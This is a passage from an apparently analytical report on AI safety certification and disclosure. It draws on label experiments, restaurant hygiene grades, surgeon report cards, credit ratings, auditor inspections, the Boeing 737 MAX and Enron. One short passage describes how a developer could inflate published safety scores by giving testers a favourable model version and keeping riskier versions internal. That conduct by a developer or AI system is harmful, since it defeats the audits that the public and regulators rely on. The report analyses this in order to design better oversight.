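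The verified system did make people feel that they understood their adviser better, although they had learned little about how it chose investments. This could be a bad sign, since people who wrongly feel well informed have less reason to ask questions.

The wording may explain why trust didn't rise. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the AI system worked correctly, and that verification did not ensure proper standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues introduced their label much more favourably, saying that a panel of experts had verified that the system met the criteria. If such caveats cancel out a label's effect, an AI auditor that explains its limits will persuade fewer people than one that doesn't. This is only a guess, because no experiment here tested the same label with and without caveats.

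Tausch and colleagues also report how Wischnewski and colleagues explained their own result. A label may raise trust in a system that people doubt, but add nothing once they consider it trustworthy enough. This would explain why Scharowski and colleagues saw the largest gains for high-stakes systems, where trust started lower, but not why the stakes made no difference in the British experiment.

### When a certified system performs badly

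Tausch and colleagues later told half of the same investors that their imaginary money had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They explained that market conditions were partly responsible. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a large effect. People rated successful advisers 4.91 out of 7 for dependability and unsuccessful ones 3.42. The result of a single investment, which is partly luck, affected trust far more than a mathematical proof did.

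*Certified But Imperfect* examined how people respond when they see for themselves that a certified system is unreliable. Its 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and the experiment varied whether the system was certified and how reliable it was. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, people initially trusted certified systems somewhat more than uncertified ones (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant with them. After they had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and certification no longer had a direct effect on trust. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

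The summary also reports that when the system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. People who have seen a system make several mistakes may start to ignore it even when it is right, and certification seems to have reduced this tendency. The certificate therefore had some benefit even for the users who were disappointed.

Ideally people would also blame the certifier. Suppose an insurer thinks a certifier is equally likely to be the careful kind described earlier, which passes 20% of unsound claims, or a lax kind, which passes 80%. If the insurer learns that the certifier passed an unsound claim, it should raise its probability that the certifier is lax from 50% to 80%. When the certifier passes another claim, the insurer's belief in that claim should then rise from 0.70 to only about 0.77, compared with 0.82 before the mistake. People who blame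 only the product will keep overrating the certifier's other approvals.

In the bacteria experiment, experience corrected people's trust because they used the system repeatedly and could see how it performed. Users of a frontier model also get plenty of experience with it, but a year of receiving good code gives them reason to trust it only as a programmer. They learn almost nothing about whether its safeguards would stop someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. If people react to AI models as the investors did to their advisers, they will come to trust the safeguards as well.

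### Why more trust can be a bad result

The label experiments by Scharowski and colleagues and by de Almeida and colleagues did not vary whether the label was deserved. The systems were hypothetical, so participants could judge them only by the description. Believing it was reasonable, but they would presumably have believed the same description even if the audit had been careless.

Suppose 70 of 100 AI systems are sound and 30 are not, and that without labels, people would use half of each group. A certifier then examines all 100, and people use 70% of the systems that get its label. As before, both certifiers pass 95% of sound systems, but the careful one passes 20% of unsound systems and the lax one passes 80%. The result depends on which certifier examines the systems and on how people treat systems without a label.

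| Certifier | Share of unlabelled systems people use | Sound systems in use | Unsound systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35 | 15 |
| Careful | 50% | 48 | 16 |
| Careful | 30% | 48 | 11 |
| Lax | 50% | 48 | 20 |
| Lax | 30% | 48 | 19 |

A researcher who looked only at labelled systems would find both certifiers equally successful, since use rises from 50% to 70% with each. But with the lax certifier, people use more unsound systems than they would without labels. They also use more sound systems, which may make the result acceptable for music recommendations, but not when one unsound system could do enormous harm.

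Even the careful certifier reduces the use of unsound systems only if people become warier of systems without a label. De Almeida and colleagues call this loss of trust in unlabelled systems a negative spillover, and it can be unfair to a small developer that has a sound product but can't afford an audit. But a label that only raises trust in approved systems does little for safety, though it helps the approved companies promote their products.

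To measure calibrated trust, an experiment has to include good and bad systems and check whether people can tell them apart better with the label than without it. The researchers also need to know which systems are good, which is easy if they built them.

### A market with bad systems mixed in

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on disclosures in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They paid 330 people for correct answers to 30 questions, ten each on whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each question, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. After each question, participants learned whether the answer was right and were shown ten new systems.

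The researchers designed good systems to be right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15% of the time. All the good systems scored high on accuracy tests, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data kept them from doing as well in real use. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others got partial disclosure, which showed the accuracy score. A third group got full disclosure, which also showed the quality of the training data and therefore revealed exactly which systems were good.

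A high accuracy score was thus like a pass from a certifier that approves every sound system and a third of the unsound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. How informative such a pass is depends on the share of bad systems, which the researchers varied between three, six and nine out of ten. In the table, the chances of a right answer follow from the design of the experiment, and the last column gives the measured gain. A right answer earned 30 coins.

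| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Right answers from a system picked blindly | Right answers from a high-scoring system | Gain from partial disclosure, in coins per ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Partial disclosure was worth a little more than one extra right answer in ten when there were three bad systems, and slightly less than one when there were six. Participants who saw the scores earned about as much with six bad systems as with three, so disclosure nearly made up for the doubling. It gave no clear benefit when there were nine.

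Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as bad systems became more common. Part of this decline was unavoidable. When nine systems were bad, three of the four with high scores were bad, so someone who always followed the scores would choose a bad one 75% of the time. The sensible strategy in that market was to work without AI, since earlier studies suggested that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

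Participants didn't follow that strategy. Those with partial or no disclosure delegated about 33% of decisions when nine systems were bad and only about 60% when three were. They adjusted in the right direction but much too little. Feedback after every question hardly helped, and their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved over time.

Partial disclosure did not change how often people delegated to AI, but it improved their results because they chose better systems when they did. Researchers who measured only trust in AI, or willingness to use it, would probably have concluded that the scores made no difference. Seals might likewise have helped people choose better systems even where studies found no effect, and people might have chosen worse systems where studies found more trust.

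The 30 people who got full disclosure almost always avoided the bad systems when they delegated, and earned about 91 coins more per ten questions than people who got no disclosure. Most surprisingly, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Answering the remaining questions themselves cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have expected to earn by always delegating.

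Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI for reasons that the disclosed facts didn't address. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The full-disclosure group was also small, and the researchers tested it only in the market with nine bad systems, so we can't tell whether people would delegate more in a better market.

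This is a problem for the argument that disclosure will lead well-informed buyers to choose good products over bad ones. The buyers in Grossman's model act on everything they learn, but these participants earned less than they could have even when the information was complete, free and easy to understand. Partial disclosure did rather well by comparison, as a single accurate number shown next to the decision helped people who knew nothing about how the systems worked.

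A safety disclosure would rarely be as simple as these scores. The participants could rely on the scores because the researchers had fixed how often a bad system would get a high one, but frontier AI developers can choose which results to report. The participants also bore the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people other than the buyer.

### Short and detailed disclosures

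Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, studied how much detail people want about the use of AI in writing news, and how they react to it. All 40 participants first read four articles with no disclosure. Half then read articles with a one-line disclosure of how AI had been used, while the other half got a paragraph that described the AI system's tasks, said that humans had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers had told everyone to read the disclosures, but six people admitted that they hadn't noticed or read them in at least one session, which left 34 for the analysis.

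| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Share of articles whose source readers chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and the one-line disclosure did not lower trust in either. Fewer people wanted to subscribe after reading detailed disclosures, although the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clearer when the disclosure described heavy use of AI, after which only 22% would subscribe.

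Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the longer version, mainly because it seemed more transparent, while 11 preferred the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice with a link to more information. OpenAI's short overview and long system card for GPT-6 Astra roughly follow this pattern, though the system card is much longer than a paragraph.

The experiment was small, and the session without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the changes. The detailed version differed from the short one in content as well as length. Its promise of human review, or its address for reporting errors, may have made readers think about what could go wrong. Prajod and colleagues had intended to treat source-checking as a sign of distrust, but in interviews readers more often said they had checked because the topic interested them.

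Like most of the label studies, this one can't show whether the change in people's trust was warranted. All the articles had involved AI, including those in the first session, and the researchers didn't compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones. The disclosure left readers who trusted the articles less better informed if heavy use of AI makes lifestyle articles less reliable, but misled them if it doesn't. A newspaper that looked only at its subscriptions would choose the single-line disclosure in either case, and an AI company that tested its safety disclosures on customers would probably make a similar choice.

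### From job applications to catastrophic risk

None of the studies described here asks people to judge a catastrophic risk, gives them a real audit report on a frontier model, or asks a representative sample who they would want checking the developers of such models. The closest ones are about hiring, diagnosis and loans, where a mistake can badly harm one person but will usually come to light.

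The results probably carry over best where they depend on how people read a label. There is little reason to expect someone who misunderstands "fair user interaction" to do better with "low risk at assurance level 1", the kind of graded conclusion that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish. People could easily mistake the 1 for the best grade, when it is the lowest level of scrutiny. It would be worth testing that wording before auditors use it, and a survey could do so in a week.

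Reactions to the risk itself are harder to predict. People who trusted a label on a hiring system might demand much more from a label on a model that could help someone start an epidemic, or might refuse to rely on any label. The size of the stakes made a difference in the Swiss survey but not in the British experiment, and neither study included stakes nearly this large.

A better experiment would use legislators' staff and insurance underwriters, whose decisions matter more here than those of a typical online volunteer. Researchers could take published evaluations of real models and prepare several versions, some with a serious weakness in the safeguards and some without. Specialists would decide beforehand which versions deserved to pass. Each participant would then get the full report, a summary by the auditor or a bare label, and decide whether to insure the product or call for a delay.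 Researchers would judge each format by how much more often participants accepted the sound versions than the unsound ones. A format that made them accept more of both would count as a failure.

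## Records from industries that publish inspections and ratings

For decades, governments and private firms have published judgments that can close a restaurant or end a surgeon's career. Nobody in the label experiments faced such stakes. The records show how people behave when real money or health is involved, and they cover years rather than the hour an experiment lasts. They also show how the companies being judged respond, which most of the label experiments could not.

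It is hard to tell from such records what disclosure caused, because other things change at the same time. If fewer people fall ill after a city starts grading its restaurants, the cause may be the grades or a cool summer. Researchers usually compare the change in illness with the change over the same period in similar places without grades. This works only if illness would have changed by the same amount in both places had there been no grades, and that assumption failed in the best-known study of disclosure.

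### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards in restaurant windows. From January 1998, inspectors gave an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants below 70 got a card with their score. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the cards, and most soon required it.

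*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined the county's inspection records with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant), rose by only 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Customers evidently read the grades, which gave restaurants a financial reason to earn an A.

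Inspection scores also rose, by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. But inspectors might have marked more generously because they knew a B would cost a restaurant money. Scores can rise without any cleaning, as they did when a change in the scoring rules six months before the grades raised the average by about 8 points. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which don't depend on inspectors' leniency, and estimated that the grades had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

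This made Los Angeles the standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had meant to build on the result with a randomised trial of grades in the Seattle area. While planning it, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. They wondered why a drop had been so easy to detect in Los Angeles. They extended the admissions data from five years to 26 and added the cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

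The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before restaurant grading began. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Illness then fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
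|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had no outbreak to recover from. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect when they applied the study's method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

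Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the drop was not statistically significant relative to the rest of the south, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The eggs explain the drop better, since illness began to fall years before the grades were introduced. The grades could still have affected health, because Ho and colleagues warned in a working-paper version that sounder methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect in these data.

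The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But the rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the hospital data, which served as a check on whether inspectors had become more lenient, no longer support the grades. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which collects evidence on disclosure policies, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An A may therefore have become easier to get while also becoming more valuable.

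Later studies suggest that the way officials present a grade matters a good deal. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, in which the researchers posted hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one alert were less likely to receive a second. Such an alert takes readers little effort to use, because they see it only when there is a problem.

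Letting restaurants decide whether to post their grades works less well. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Under the unravelling argument, every restaurant except the worst should disclose, but the better A restaurants in Maricopa posted their grades less often than the weaker A restaurants. The researchers think the best restaurants held back to show that they didn't need to prove anything. A diner who treated every missing grade as a bad sign would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

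### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Surgeons have more control over their published results than restaurants have over their inspections, because surgeons can choose their patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look worse than they were. But surgeons can see signs of illness that are never recorded in a database, and can improve their published rates by turning away patients who have them.

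An invented example shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose surgery kills 1% of healthier patients and 10% of very sick ones, and 20% of the very sick die without it. The surgeon's skill is the same in both rows.

| | Operations | Deaths in surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among those turned away | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon accepts 80 healthier and 20 very sick patients | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8% | 0 | 2.8 |
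| Surgeon turns away 10 of the very sick | 90 | 1.8 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The published rate improves by more than a quarter even though one more patient dies. An analyst who studied only the patients who had surgery would conclude that publication had saved lives.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues avoided this problem by studying everyone who might have needed the operation. They used records of elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, about 1.8 million cases. Surgeons can't easily influence who is in that group, because a heart attack is an emergency. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

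Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The number of bypasses went up, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients became less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 9%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. There was some evidence that more of them died, but it depended on the date the researchers assumed the report cards took effect.

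Looking only at people who had bypass surgery, Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had reported similar improvements and credited the report cards. But Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass.

The report cards did some good. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The study covers at most four years, too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to invest in better care. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that over this period the harm outweighed the benefits. Publicity seems to drive both the benefits and the harm. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality*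 (2012), a blog post on this research, notes that studies found quality improvements and patient selection only where the public could see the results.

A developer with a published safety score could select its cases in much the same way. It could raise its score without reducing the danger by sending outside testers the version of its model most likely to do well, keeping a riskier version for internal use or for a few large customers, and making no claim about subjects in which its safeguards are weak.

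If someone published how many of each AI certifier's approved models later failed, as a non-expert would want, certifiers might protect their records by declining difficult clients. The models that most need a competent examination would then go to certifiers with little reputation to lose, or to no certifier at all.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a given operation, since surgeons have much less influence over who falls ill than over whom they operate on. For AI, that would mean scoring every model a developer runs, including those it uses only internally, and letting someone else choose the versions and tasks to test. Some selection would remain because developers decide what to build, but they would find it much harder to improve their scores by leaving out the worst cases.

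### Credit ratings: a public verdict and private reasons

Credit rating agencies publish a grade for almost every large corporate bond but far less of the analysis behind it. John Moody sold the first ratings of securities to investors in a printed volume in 1909. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that these ratings changed bond yields and reduced the gap between what different people in the market knew. At the time, no law required anyone to use the ratings, so investors must have found the grades informative in themselves.

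The agencies later began charging the companies they rated instead of investors. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest in 1974.

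Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where agencies and issuers have the most to gain from generous ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from more recent research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated both by an agency that issuers pay and by one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

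Ratings can become more generous and still become more informative, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they started charging issuers. Suppose an agency gives a good rating to 60% of sound bonds and 15% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If it later gives good ratings to 90% of sound bonds and 18% of unsound ones, it is more generous to both, but the likelihood ratio rises to 5. This could happen if paying clients gave the agency more information, or if their fees paid for better analysis. The history of ratings therefore shows that payment by the client raises ratings, but leaves some doubt about whether readers end up worse informed.

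The effect of competition is also disputed. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields.

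S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe investments, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Investors who relied on the grades could not have seen this change, because S&P still used the same letters.

Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default as well in the affected industries as elsewhere, so companies there were not harder to judge. Hiding bad ratings, the problem in the rating-shopping model, is also an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn think reputation may explain the decline, since an agency that expects smaller future profits has less to lose from a bad name. But a later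 analysis that accounted for differences between industries in another way found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, so the decline is not firmly established.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated it, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. If investors had seen both opinions, the disagreement would have given them a warning anyone could understand. An AI certifier that publishes dissent among its staff gives non-experts the same kind of warning.

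Bonds also default often enough for outsiders to eventually discover that a rating has become less informative, an advantage that AI certification lacks. Even so, Becker and Milbourn describe this feedback as slow and imprecise, and researchers needed more than a decade of data to measure the change.

### Publishing inspections of the auditors

Hygiene grades and credit ratings describe the party being certified. The closest record of disclosure about certifiers themselves comes from American accounting. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The board decides which firms may do this work, investigates them and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection.

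The public part of each report describes audits in which inspectors found serious shortcomings, without naming the client. By law, criticisms of how the firm controls the quality of its work stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but it denies outsiders the findings most useful for judging the firm as a whole. The public part is also easy to misread. Inspectors concentrate on audits they consider risky, so the share with faults is not the firm's normal error rate.

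Inspection appears to improve auditing. Some foreign governments did not let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors on their territory, and *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares those auditors with ones the board could inspect. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Since the board both inspects and publishes, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from publication.

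Evidence on how clients use inspection reports on auditors is less encouraging. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not seem to treat the reports as a useful signal of audit quality when choosing an auditor. It argued that the public had learned more from the earlier system, in which audit firms reviewed one another, because those reviews disclosed weaknesses in quality control. Clients did respond to serious, specific findings. *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?* (Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, 2013) found that companies were more likely to drop a small auditor after inspectors reported that it had missed breaches of accounting rules.

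Together, the results suggest that auditors work more carefully when someone competent may re-examine their files, whether or not the public reads the outcome. If so, non-experts could benefit from inspections of AI auditors without following them. Publication would still matter for judging the inspectors. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* calls for "transparency about transparency" in restaurant grading, meaning that officials should release detailed inspection data so that others can examine how well the system works. If a board published its findings on AI auditors in comparable form, researchers could notice if its inspectors had become too lenient.

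AI developers can't be relied on to drop weak auditors. A listed company has some reason to drop an auditor that gets a bad inspection report, because investors who distrust the company's accounts may charge it more for capital. An AI developer doesn't have this incentive if its customers don't ask about its auditor.

### When publication improved conduct

Publishing results worked best when people could act on them at once and those being judged had few ways to improve their results except by doing better. The table compares these and other conditions with the situation in frontier AI.

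| Condition | Experience elsewhere | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can act on the result when they choose | Diners could avoid a C, and revenue shifted towards A restaurants | Partly: customers can switch models, but most people at risk are not customers |
| An outsider scores everyone on the same scale | County inspectors did, though not always consistently | No: there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit |
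| The judged party can't select its cases | Surgeons could, and sicker patients suffered | Mostly no: developers usually decide which versions outsiders see |
| Real outcomes can expose a misleading score | Defaults tested ratings slowly; illness figures were too erratic to test hygiene grades | For common, visible failures only |
| Someone competent inspects the certifier | Audit quality improved where the PCAOB could inspect | Possible, if inspectors can read the auditors' files and repeat some tests |

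Erlei and colleagues note that most evidence on disclosure comes from goods that are relatively simple to regulate. Even for restaurant kitchens, which are among the simple cases, researchers took about 15 years to discover that the evidence that disclosure improved health did not hold up. We should therefore not expect to establish quickly that published safety scores for AI work.

A regulator could create some of the missing conditions. Catastrophes would still be too rare to test a score against, but the regulator could stop developers from choosing which versions are tested, for example by selecting them at random from all those in use inside and outside the company. The experience with surgeons suggests doing this before publishing any scores, because developers will have the most reason to choose favorable cases once scores are public.

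## Case histories of certifiers that failed and certifiers that held up

Unlike averages over thousands of restaurants or bonds, official inquiries can sometimes show how a particular certifier came to approve something dangerous, because investigators can demand internal records and question staff under oath. Brundage and colleagues argue that the record of other industries justifies outsiders' scepticism of companies that check their own work. Some companies' self-checks have clearly failed, but outside certifiers with excellent access have failed too, and one industry's private inspectorate has kept its reputation for decades.

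### Boeing staff certify a Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. Both aircraft had a new software feature called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought it.

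Boeing's own employees had done most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate this work to a manufacturer's qualified staff, who represent the agency while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval. Aviation authorities worldwide delegate certification work because a company's engineers know its aircraft best. With delegation in place, American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

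The representatives could see nearly everything at Boeing, but the FAA depended heavily on what they and the company told it. In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, and did not repeat several tests afterwards. That June, Boeing engineers asked whether pilots would have trouble if a faulty sensor set off the software repeatedly, but their colleagues largely dismissed the concern. In several other cases the representatives raised safety issues inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. The agency first learned in full how MCAS worked in January 2019, almost two years after approving the aircraft.

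Anyone could have understood the warning in the results of a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, which more than 520 members of its certification unit took. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. The public learned of this only because a whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, he pointed out that 97% of respondents knew how to report undue pressure.

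Pilots didn't know MCAS existed. Even after the first crash, the FAA removed a reference to it from a draft emergency notice to airlines. The FAA estimated at the time that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public a year later, after the second crash. Most passengers could not have judged the design of MCAS, but many would have understood the estimate, as would the airlines and pilots' unions that could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

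The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, so its harsher judgments are partly political. Its facts are harder to dismiss, because they come largely from some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and a draft FAA review of MCAS agreed. They may well have been right, which is worse for anyone relying on a certificate than a violation would be. Passengers took the approval of Boeing's representatives to mean that the aircraft was safe, but the representatives only had to show that it met the rules.

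The FAA still delegates some certification to manufacturers. In July 2026 it again allowed Boeing to issue the certificates that clear individual new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that the decision followed months of data and safety reviews. The FAA calls Boeing's certifying unit "an independent group within the company" and expects its own inspectors to spend more time finding risks early in production. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, since developers have most of the expertise. If they do, they should at least require the developer's safety staff to report unresolved concerns directly to the regulator.

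### Arthur Andersen had seen Enron's books

Lack of access does not explain Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the energy company's accounts every year. Shortly before filing for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chairman put the losses at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion in wealth.

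Andersen's staff worked inside Enron's headquarters and knew the company as well as any outsider could. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) found that Enron's board had let Andersen provide internal auditing and consulting while also serving as the outside auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen also collected $5.7 million for advice connected with the partnerships that Enron used to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. Andersen was therefore auditing arrangements it had helped design.

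Andersen behaved worse than economic models of reputation would predict. Its global revenue was about $9 billion a year, some 170 times what Enron paid, so protecting one client made no financial sense if the firm saw even a 1% chance that doing so would destroy it. But the Houston partner who ran the Enron audit had built his career on that client and stood to lose far more from a quarrel than the firm did. Andersen had specialists outside the client team who reviewed difficult accounting questions. When one objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen took him off the work. A large AI auditor could have the same problem if the person who signs the report depends on a single developer.

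In 1999 Andersen's lead partner told Enron's directors that some of the company's accounting was high-risk and that others might take a different view of it. Investors got the standard audit opinion, which stated in a few paragraphs that the accounts fairly presented Enron's position. It did not disclose how close the auditors thought some of the judgments had been. Publishing Andersen's private warning would have narrowed the expectations gap considerably. Even a non-expert investor who didn't know what the partnerships did could have made good use of a warning that the accounting was "high-risk".

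American courts expected more than compliance with technical rules. The Senate subcommittee quotes an appeals court that said the "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture of the company. Enron's directors and auditors seem to have asked mainly whether each transaction could be defended on its own. Brundage and colleagues warn AI auditors against a similar mistake, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor who tests one component in isolation may find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion about the whole company.

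People outside Enron noticed its accounting problems first. In late 2000 the investor James Chanos, who makes money when share prices fall, read the company's published accounts and found returns that looked too low and dealings with partnerships that he couldn't make sense of. In March 2001 a journalist at *Fortune* asked how Enron earned its money. That August the Enron executive Sherron Watkins wrote to the chairman about the accounting. Enron had written the relevant notes so obscurely that few readers could follow them, but disclosure still did some good because Chanos had a strong motive to look for bad news.

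A committee of Enron's board later concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. An Andersen partner dismissed this as a self-review meant to shift blame. His objection had some merit, because one committee member had chaired the board's finance committee for years. But the Senate subcommittee, which issued subpoenas and gathered over a million pages of documents, found that Andersen had not been independent. It recommended that companies stop using the same firm for auditing and consulting, and Congress banned most of these combinations in 2002.

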